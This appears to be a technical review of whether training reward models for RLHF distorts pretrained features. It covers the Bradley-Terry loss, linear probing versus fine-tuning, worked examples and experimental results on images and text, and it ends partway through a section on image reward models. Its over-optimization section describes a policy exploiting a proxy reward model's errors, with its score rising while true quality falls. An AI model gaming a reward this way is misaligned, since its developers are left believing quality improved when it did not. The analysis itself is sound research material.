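# Does reward model training distort pretrained features and harm judgment on unfamiliar inputs?

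## How reward models are trained and what counts as unfamiliar input

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard procedure for turning a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further, for example in best-of-n sampling, where a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

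Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a very large body of text and training it further on a much smaller set of human comparisons. Researchers disagree about whether this further training damages what the model learned in pretraining, and about whether such damage explains reward models' mistakes on inputs unlike their training data.

### From language model to reward model

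A language model has two parts, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out in formal terms. The backbone reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state. The unembedding matrix then converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the unembedding matrix and put a reward head in its place. In the default design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the head is a single linear layer on the hidden state of the last token:

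r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state, and w and b the weights of the head. The vectors h are the features from which the head computes the reward. In a model with seven billion weights and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the head has about four thousand weights and the backbone has the rest. The backbone starts with its pretrained weights, but the head has no counterpart in pretraining, so its weights start at random values.

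The training signal comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69 percent. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This is about 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, since the formula uses only the difference.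 A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

The same formula determines how training changes each part of the network. If the person chose A, training raises the score difference, and the loss gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. The update moves the head's weights, w, in the direction h_A − h_B. If the backbone is also trained, the hidden states change too: h_A moves in the direction of w, which is random at the start of training, and h_B moves the opposite way.

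### How much of the network to train

A linear probe is the most cautious option, since it freezes the backbone and trains only the linear head. Full fine-tuning is at the other end and updates every weight in both the backbone and the head. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) lies between the two. It keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, the two thin matrices of a rank-8 addition have only 65,536 in total.

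Other methods train all the weights but limit how far they move. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving. L2-SP adds a penalty to the loss, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², which grows with the squared distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀. Interpolation averages the two sets of weights after training, using (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where the developer chooses α between 0 and 1. L2-SP and interpolation apply directly only to a reward model's backbone, because its head has no pretrained values.

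Of these options, only the linear probe guarantees that the features stay the same. The others limit how the weights can change, but even a small change in the weights can change the hidden states a lot for some inputs.

"Aggressive" fine-tuning can mean training more of the weights, using a higher learning rate (larger steps), making more passes over the data (epochs), or training on a narrower range of prompts and responses. These choices need not have the same effect, and even repeating data had different effects in two studies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on annotators' rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, so each response appeared in several pairs. When the developers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted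 within a single pass; when they kept all pairs from one prompt in the same training step, it did not. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that making four passes instead of one did not change the quality of the responses their reward models selected, whereas four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. Their labels came from another model and contained no random errors, which may be why repetition did no harm.

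Reward models are now usually trained in one pass over the data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained all the weights of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters this way, at a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and with 600 comparisons per update. Training therefore took one update on their smallest set, of 600 comparisons, and 500 updates on their largest, of 300,000. Whether this counts as aggressive training depends on which of the four meanings of "aggressive" is used.

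### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. This division is rather coarse for reward models, because the prompt, the response and the standard of judgment can each change independently.

New prompts are the most obvious kind of unfamiliar input, such as when a model trained on summaries has to judge computer code. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that fixed test sets cover little of this kind of shift. They instead start with a large pool of unlabeled prompts, look for cases where two reward models disagree, and have a separate judge decide which model was right.

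Responses can also be unfamiliar when the prompts are not, because they are longer or more formal than those used in training or come from a different language model. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on 1,097 requests, each with four responses in different styles. They had language models rewrite the prompts so that only one of the four styles was appropriate. For example, one version of a request about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation that suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The highest accuracy was 69.97 percent for ranking pairs of responses, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 49.27 percent for choosing the right response out of four. Zhou and Li did not test the same models on matched familiar prompts, so these figures show that accuracy is low but not how much the change of style lowered it.

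New annotation rules are different because they change the correct answer itself. The InstructGPT developers measured a mild form of this by dividing their annotators into five groups, training reward models on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4 percent for annotators whose choices were in the training data and 69.6 percent for the others. All of the annotators worked under the same instructions, however, and changing the instructions could well reduce accuracy more. If annotators begin to value brevity, a reward model cannot infer this from the text unless the prompt mentions it.

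The last kind of unfamiliar input is the output of a policy that has trained against the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a generalization gap for this case as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the responses behind its training data and how well it does so on the optimized policy's responses. Unlike the other shifts, this one is partly caused by the reward model, because the policy will produce more of any kind of response that the reward model overrates.

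Common tests mix these cases. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained reward models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They treated three other datasets as out-of-distribution because their prompts and responses have a different distribution. But those datasets also had different labelers and labeling criteria, so we can't tell from a lower score on such a test which change was responsible.

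### An early measurement

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to vary prompts and responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested one small reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, on human comparisons of English summaries similar to those it had trained on. To make the inputs less familiar, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Their calibration measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so zero is ideal.

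| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.53% |
| Translated | English | 70.29% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.69% | 20.03% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.44% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. The Bradley-Terry formula may partly explain this gap. It uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so anything an odd prompt adds equally to both scores cancels out. In a further experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When responses were lightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on clean text, although it was doubtful whether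 the original human preferences still applied.

LeVine and colleagues suspect that the model performed as well as it did on translated text because pretraining had given it features that different languages share. If so, some useful pretrained features survived the preference training. The experiment cannot confirm this because it has no frozen backbone for comparison, and it covers only one model and one task. Translation errors may also have made some good summaries worse.

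### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is the point at which a policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues studied it with a substitute. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the human annotators and labeled the comparisons. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the policy was then free to exploit the proxies' errors. Gao and colleagues expressed the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

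R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve climbs until d = α/2β and then turns down, even as the proxy's own score goes on rising.

Random noise in the proxy could explain why the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy reward, but under the simple noise model that Gao and colleagues analyze, it could not explain why the gold reward declines. They therefore attribute the decline mainly to OOD failure, an interpretation of the curves that they did not test separately. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then write answers far longer than any that the annotators saw. A reward model can thus do well on held-out pairs and still misjudge the responses that the policy eventually learns to write.

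Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a more formal account. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly can only approximate them, and the best approximation for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best for a later policy's, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. They retrained the reward model on the same comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy was likely to produce. In a summarization task judged by a gold model, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. The new weights account for only part of the gain, because the method also lets the policy drift further from its starting point. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6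 to 67.5 percent, compared with 71.7 percent for the full method.

Scarce data can be enough to stop a policy from improving, so over-optimization alone doesn't show that the backbone's features are damaged. Aouad and colleagues use a model with no features, only responses of random quality and a limited number M of comparisons between them, to derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward. The ceiling grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the policy's KL divergence budget. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization has no reliable information left to use. In their experiments, √log M fitted the peak gold reward of the 0.6-billion-parameter models very closely (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990).

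*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for RLHF to produce a good policy, because much also depends on the rest of the training setup.

### Four explanations

Four views compete to explain why reward models fail on unfamiliar inputs. The feature-distortion view, which goes back to *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), is that full fine-tuning from a random head changes features only along directions present in the training data, so one head no longer fits both the changed and unchanged features. The faulty-data view is that the preference pairs are too narrow or reward the wrong things, and any model that fits them well will learn their faults. Advocates of small heads on frozen features argue that pretraining already supplies most of what good judgment requires, and that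 a small head can find it without any change to the backbone. The fourth view emphasizes how the reward is read out. It can come from a new scoring head, from the model's own probabilities for a response, or from a verdict the model writes in words. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these three types discriminative, implicit and generative.

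## The case that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

The feature-distortion view comes from research on image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing and found that fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images but less accurate on unfamiliar ones. A fully trained network can represent everything that a probe can, so limited capacity can't explain the lower accuracy on unfamiliar images. They argue that the head and the features change together and settle on a combination that suits only the training data. They proved this for a simple linear model and checked whether deep networks behave the same way.

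### A linear model of fine-tuning

The model has two layers and no nonlinear steps. An input x is a list of d numbers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns x into a much shorter list of k features, Bx. The head is a vector v that turns those features into a prediction, vᵀBx. The correct output has the same form, v★ᵀB★x, so at least one combination of backbone and head is right for every input. Pretraining supplies a backbone B₀ that is close to B★. The rows of the matrix X are the training inputs, Y holds their correct outputs, and the loss L is the sum of squared errors. The training inputs cover only some of the d dimensions.

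Fine-tuning changes the backbone by following the gradient

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then Xu = 0 and multiplying the gradient by u gives zero. The features Bu therefore keep their pretrained values however long training lasts, while the features of the training inputs change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. An even change would do no harm. If training doubled every feature, a head half as large would give the same predictions everywhere. After an uneven change, the head fits the new features but is applied to the old ones when an input is unfamiliar.

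### A worked example

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the true weights are (2, 2). Pretraining has produced a single feature, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and multiplying it by 2√2 (about 2.83) gives the correct output for every input. But x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning input, so the labels contain no information about how x₂ affects the output.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and trains only the head v. Fitting the training data requires v/√2 = 2, so v ≈ 2.83 and the model predicts 2x₁ + 2x₂. This is also correct on the second axis, even though the training data had no inputs there.

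Full fine-tuning also changes the feature's weights, B₁ and B₂, which both start at 1/√2, or about 0.71. B₂ never changes, because no training input has a second component. If the training steps are very small, v and B₁ grow together while v² − B₁² stays constant. With a head that starts at zero, this constant is −0.5. Training stops when the model fits the data, which happens when vB₁ = 2. Together, these two equations give B₁ ≈ 1.51 and v ≈ 1.33. For the input (0, 1), the model then predicts 1.33 × 0.71, or about 0.94, when the correct output is 2. The prediction is too low because the growth in B₁ let the head fit the training data at only 1.33, while B₂ stayed at 0.71.

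The result depends on where the head starts:

| Starting head | Final head | Final B₁ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.06 |
| −1 | −1.51 | −1.33 | 2 | −1.06 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.81 |
| 2.83 (from a probe) | 2.83 | 0.71 | 2 | 2 |

Every row fits the training data perfectly, so the good model and the bad ones have the same training loss. When the head starts at −1, fine-tuning reverses the sign of B₁, so the model gets the sign of the second axis wrong. The last row is LP-FT, which trains a probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network from there. The loss is already zero when fine-tuning begins, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

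In this example, early stopping makes the prediction worse on both axes. Starting from a zero head, the prediction for (0, 1) is 0.71v, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.94 as v grows.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The general theorem gives a lower limit on the error of fine-tuning on unfamiliar data. At every moment of training,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w★‖) / (1 + ‖w★‖)² − ε ],

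where L_ood is the mean squared error on the unfamiliar data and w★ = B★ᵀv★ are the true weights. The other symbols correspond to the theorem's assumptions:

- ε is the error in the pretrained features, measured as the distance between B₀ and B★ after the best possible rotation. The features must be good. If ε is larger than the term before it, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem has no force.
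- Σ describes how the test inputs spread over the d dimensions, and σ_min(Σ) is their spread in the direction where it is smallest. It must be above zero, so the shift has to be large enough to bring in directions that the training data lack.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine must be above zero, which means that the missing directions matter to all the features.
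- φ measures how badly the starting head fits, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv★)² − (v★ᵀv★)²|. It is usually large for a head that starts at zero or at random values.

The proof shows that if the head starts far from v★, then whenever training stops, the model is wrong either in the directions the training data cover or in those they lack. Features don't change in the directions the data lack, so the model can be right there only if its head gets close to v★, which requires a large change in the head. But vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during training, as v² − B₁² did in the example, so a large change in the head forces a large change in the features of the training inputs. The head that suits the unchanged features is then wrong for the changed ones.

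Kumar and colleagues also proved that, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's error on unfamiliar data becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. On familiar data, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are at all imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them. Their result for LP-FT is much weaker because it covers only perfect features, where the probe alone would already be right everywhere. It proves that fine-tuning from a good head does no harm in that case, but leaves open whether it helps when the features are imperfect.

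### Evidence from image classifiers

The experiments used ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. In one, the networks learned to recognize objects in sketches and then had to recognize them in photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they learned to classify satellite images of North America and then received images of Africa and Europe. Kumar and colleagues chose the settings for each method, such as the learning rate for fine-tuning and the strength of regularization for the probe, by accuracy on familiar validation images. The average accuracies were:

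| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. It led by 24 percentage points on the sketch task and by 18 on each of two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On the other five sets it won, it led by 2 to 6 points. The training sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so scarce data alone does not explain the pattern.

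Where fine-tuning beat the probe, the results are consistent with the theory. The two exceptions to the probe's lead, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are test sets whose creators tried to replicate the original data closely. On CIFAR-10.1, fine-tuning scored 92.3 percent and the probe scored 82.7. Feature quality also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a weaker pretrained network, MoCo-v1, on a task with 17 groups of animals, fine-tuning beat the probe on unfamiliar animals too, by 71 percent to 66.

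In tests of the mechanism, choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the unfamiliar test images raised fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the probe. No developer could tune this way in practice. On the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, compared with 0.0011 and 0.0009 for LP-FT.

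The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but its small size makes it less convincing. In the linear model, features outside the training directions do not move at all, whereas here the features of unfamiliar images moved 89 percent as far as those of familiar ones. All images pass through the same weights in a deep network, so training on some of them changes the features of nearly all. The benefit of LP-FT is good evidence that the starting head matters, but weaker evidence that the errors come from uneven movement rather than movement in general.

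### What a good starting head does not solve

LP-FT can preserve pretrained features and still produce a model that relies on the wrong ones. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, tested this with images made of two halves. One half showed an object or animal from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and determined the correct label. The other half showed a handwritten digit that matched the label in 95, 99 or 100 percent of the training images. Digits are much easier to recognize than birds or trucks, so a network can score well in training by reading the digit. For the test, they took photographs from a different collection and paired them with digits at random. Accuracy on that test was:

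| Method | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

Full fine-tuning did far worse than the other methods, as the distortion view predicts. But LP-FT also relied on the digits. After training with a 100 percent match, its accuracy on the new photographs was 95.9 percent with matching digits and 75.5 percent with random ones. The frozen probe's accuracy fell almost as much, from 95.1 to 77.0 percent, so some of the reliance on digits arises without any change in the features.

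Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning stage might not correct this, because a probe that already achieves a low loss with the simple feature leaves little gradient to make the network use the complex one. The same could happen in a reward model whose probe has learned to favor longer responses because they usually win. The researchers made the probing stage harder, for example by perturbing the features during training, which raised LP-FT's accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points. The gains were smaller and varied on three ordinary image tasks. On those tasks, the features moved about as much as under standard LP-FT, so less distortion can't fully explain the gains.

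Their wider comparison included damaged images, deliberately deceptive images and the detection of images that belonged to none of the classes. LP-FT had the best average rank, but full fine-tuning was better on most of these measures when the networks learned CIFAR-10, the task on which training changed the features most. Some tasks seem to need a substantial change of features, and a method that holds them in place then does worse. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) reports that when the pretrained features are not ideal for the new task, the best starting head can come from a probe stopped before it converged, because a fully trained head leaves the backbone too little to learn from.

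LP-FT may also only postpone distortion. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that needs one more feature than pretraining supplied. The network is nonlinear, with hidden units that output zero for negative inputs. A probe can't create the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. When fine-tuning then learns the missing feature, those weights have to change back, and the existing features change with them.

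Boursier and Flammarion simulated a network that had 20 correct features, lacked one, and trained on 4,000 examples with 500 dimensions each. LP-FT did well in the first epochs and then deteriorated. To measure distortion separately from a badly fitted head, they trained a new head on the pretraining task and recorded how much error remained. By this measure, LP-FT eventually damaged the features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

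Two other methods learned the missing feature with almost no damage. One gave the backbone a much lower learning rate than the head. In the worked example above, the head would then reach 2.83 before B₁ had moved noticeably, and the model would be right on both axes. The other method applied the L2-SP penalty to the backbone. (Representation anchoring applies a similar penalty to the hidden states.) All the methods except the probe fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the differences on new data came from the path training took. However, these results come from a small artificial network. On the animal task, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than either explicit regularization or a higher learning rate for the head.

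*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion using another simplified model, in which each layer only rescales its inputs. In that model, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features. This helps most when the new task needs only some of those features.

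### LP-FT in language models

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), an approximation that treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. For one pass of training it gives the change in the features h of an input x as

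h_after(x) − h_before(x) = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ.

Here η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head and δᵢ the error on training example xᵢ. K(x, xᵢ) measures how far a training step on xᵢ also changes the features of x. In the linear model, K depends only on the inner product of the two inputs and is zero when they are orthogonal, which recovers the earlier result. In a transformer, K will rarely be exactly zero.

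The formula explains part of LP-FT's effect, since a trained head makes smaller errors δᵢ and therefore changes the features less. Tomihari and Sato found that the head's norm also contributes. On RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the norm from 0.78 to 31. With a larger norm, a small change in the features produces a large change in the output, so the network can fit its training data without moving the features far. When they scaled up the head before fine-tuning, the features generally moved less, even if the head was random. A large norm can also make a model overconfident, although rescaling its outputs afterward corrects most of this.

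To test performance on unfamiliar text, they trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of Amazon reviews and then evaluated it on three other collections of text. The last two columns of the table below show the average results across those three.

| Method | Accuracy on Amazon reviews | Accuracy on unfamiliar text | Distance features moved on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
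| Linear probe | 83.0% | 49.8% | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7% | 56.4% | 17.7 |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 58.3% | 7.7 |
| LP-FT | 88.9% | 57.1% | 2.2 |
| Probe, then LoRA | 88.2% | 54.8% | 2.2 |

These results differ sharply from those for images. The probe left the features unchanged and had the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar text. LP-FT moved the features only an eighth as far as full fine-tuning, but its 0.7-point advantage is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Probing before LoRA reduced both feature movement and accuracy. In this experiment, the distance the features moved was a poor predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar text.

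The likely reason is that RoBERTa lacks the good pretrained features that the theory assumes. On RTE, a linear probe reached 57.7 percent, not far above chance, while full fine-tuning reached 74.7. The final layer either lacked the information the task needs or held it in a form that a linear head could not use. Larger and newer language models may well have better features, so the experiment doesn't rule out distortion in reward models, but it shows that the pattern from image classifiers doesn't always carry over to text.

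The analysis is also limited to one pass of training under the NTK approximation. According to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), that approximation does not always hold when developers fine-tune language models.

### The premises applied to reward models

A reward model in the default design starts with a random head, so it meets the condition on the starting head. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) gives bounds for very wide networks that start with a random head on a pretrained backbone and stop training early, a case that earlier theory did not directly cover.

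*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a fresh reward head with one that continued from an earlier probe, using reward models for text and images. With a model of 2 billion parameters, the two ended within 0.3 points of each other on every test. With 4 billion parameters and only 2,400 preference pairs, the continued head was 7 points ahead, because training on so few pairs did not reach the optimum. A better starting head is useful whether or not fine-tuning would distort the features, so the gain is not evidence of distortion.

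Much of the theory still holds with the pairwise loss. In the linear model, the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference z between the two inputs of a pair, and the update to the backbone is proportional to vzᵀ. Features therefore stay fixed in every direction orthogonal to all the differences in the training data. Whatever the two responses share cancels out, so the training data may cover fewer directions than the same texts would if they were scored individually. The quantity vvᵀ − BBᵀ also stays constant, as in the original theory.

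Suppose annotators in the worked example compare responses that differ only on the first axis, and choose between them with the probabilities implied by the true rewards. Given enough pairs, fine-tuning from a zero head ends at the same weights as before, 2 on the first axis and 0.94 on the second. Now suppose response A is 1 unit worse than response B on the first axis and 1.5 units better on the second. The true reward difference is −2 + 3 = 1, so A is better. The fine-tuned model computes a difference of −2 + 1.41 = −0.59, so it scores B higher.

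If the annotators always agree, the outcome is even worse. The loss keeps falling as the score differences grow, so B₁ increases without limit and the second axis counts for less and less. The growth slows because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the gradient of the pairwise loss shrinks as the model becomes confident about a pair.

Which features change also depends on the pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) breaks the size of each update into the model's prediction error and the distance between the two responses' hidden states. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, the pair with more distant hidden states causes the larger update. A harmful answer and a polite refusal differ in content and style, so their hidden states tend to be far apart. A correct solution and one with a subtle mistake look alike, and their hidden states are closer together.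 Training may therefore change the features for obvious contrasts a lot and those for fine distinctions hardly at all. The original theory did not consider this unevenness.

Short training weakens the argument more. The theorem rules out early stopping as a remedy because it measures squared error, and a model stopped early gives predictions that are too small. But a reward model that only has to rank responses does not need the right scale. In the worked example, when the head has grown from zero to 0.3, the weights on the two axes are 0.23 and 0.21. Both are far too small, but they are nearly equal, as they should be, so the model correctly ranks A above B. It ranks B higher only after the weight on the first axis passes 0.84. Early stopping can therefore preserve the ranking even where it can't reduce the squared error. This works only if the head starts at or near zero, since a large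 random head may start with the wrong ranking.

Training may well stop early in this sense for many reward models, since developers now usually make one pass over the data. Distortion should be a greater danger when training runs for several epochs or uses a high learning rate.

LoRA's low-rank updates can distort pretrained features in the same way as full fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato proved that in the linear model, after one pass under the NTK approximation, the part of LoRA's training that comes from changing features is close to a constant multiple of the same part in full fine-tuning. The constant depends on the rank and on the scale of LoRA's random starting matrix, and if it is small, LoRA distorts features less. In their sentiment experiment, LoRA moved the features of unfamiliar text less than half as far as full fine-tuning did.

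The premise that the pretrained features are good is the hardest to check, because it requires that one linear head on the pretrained hidden states could judge both familiar and unfamiliar responses well. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) presents evidence that pretrained models already encode information about preferences, and that probes can use this information to label new pairs. This makes the premise plausible, at least for the kinds of preference that the probes can detect.

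Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured more directly how the form of pretrained knowledge affects later learning. They took facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They then trained all the weights on some of the places and tested the models on the rest. A model trained on the label for Paris had to give the same label for Munich without being told that the labels stood for continents. Across 70 such relations, the accuracy of a linear probe on the original model strongly predicted how well the fine-tuned model did on the held-out cases. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and it remained strong after they controlled for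 how well the model could recall the original facts.

This supports the claim that linearly readable features are valuable, but it also counts against a strong version of the distortion view, because the models still used their pretrained knowledge to answer the held-out cases after 20 epochs of full fine-tuning. However, those cases were not very unfamiliar, and the models answered through their ordinary token outputs rather than a randomly initialized head, which reward models do have. Yang and colleagues applied the distortion argument to reward models and found that, with 8,000 training pairs, a frozen backbone did better than a trained one on one of two unfamiliar tests and about equally well on the other.

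## The case that the preference data are at fault

Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in several ways. One may be more accurate but also longer, more polite and better formatted, and the label records only which response was preferred. A reward model can therefore fit the labels by using a shortcut, a cue such as length that is merely correlated with quality. According to the faulty-data view, shortcuts explain most failures on unfamiliar inputs, and limiting how far the weights move cannot remove them.

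Suppose a reward model's features measure accuracy and length perfectly, and its head has one weight for each. People care only about accuracy, so the true weights are (2, 0). But in every training pair, the more accurate response is also longer by the same number of units. Only the sum of the two weights affects the loss, so (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well, and a penalty on the size of the weights selects (1, 1). Suppose that in a new pair, response A is one unit more accurate than response B but two units shorter. The true reward difference is 2 in favor of A, but the model computes 1 − 2 = −1 and ranks B higher.

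In this example, the developer needs pairs in which the more accurate response is the shorter one. Freezing or regularizing the backbone would not help, because the features are already perfect and the mistake is in the head. Cleaner labels would not help either, because every label is correct.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

Length is the best-known shortcut in text. According to *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, some link between length and preference is hard to avoid because people usually prefer detailed responses, and detail takes more words.

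Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, describe a more general shortcut, which is to ignore the prompt. Nearly every pair in a preference dataset contains different responses, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning which response looks better in general. They tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong public reward model, on two datasets it had trained on, replacing each pair's prompt with prompts from other pairs. The score differences between the responses stayed centered on their original values.

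A reward that depends only on the response is sometimes appropriate, since a garbled answer is bad for any prompt. It becomes a mistake when it outweighs whether the response does what the prompt asked.

### Preference training and visual understanding

The most detailed case for the faulty-data view comes from reward models for images. These models score how well an image suits a text prompt, and developers use them to select or train image generators. Each training example normally has one prompt and two images, and people choose between the images partly by whether they match the prompt and partly by how good they look.

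In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured these two abilities separately. They tested agreement with human preferences on held-out pairs from ImageRewardDB, a collection of human choices between generated images. To test visual understanding, they kept the image fixed and changed the prompt, so that a reward model had to score the correct description above an incorrect one. Eight such tests covered the objects in an image and their attributes, positions and number. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

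Older reward models did poorly. ImageReward, for example, scored 52.0 percent on WhatsUp, a test of where objects are. The strongest existing model was HPSv3. To build it, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025, *HPSv3*) trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) for two epochs on 1.5 million preference pairs. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3 with a vision-language model that had no preference training. They asked that model whether the image was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

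| Model | Preference accuracy | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |

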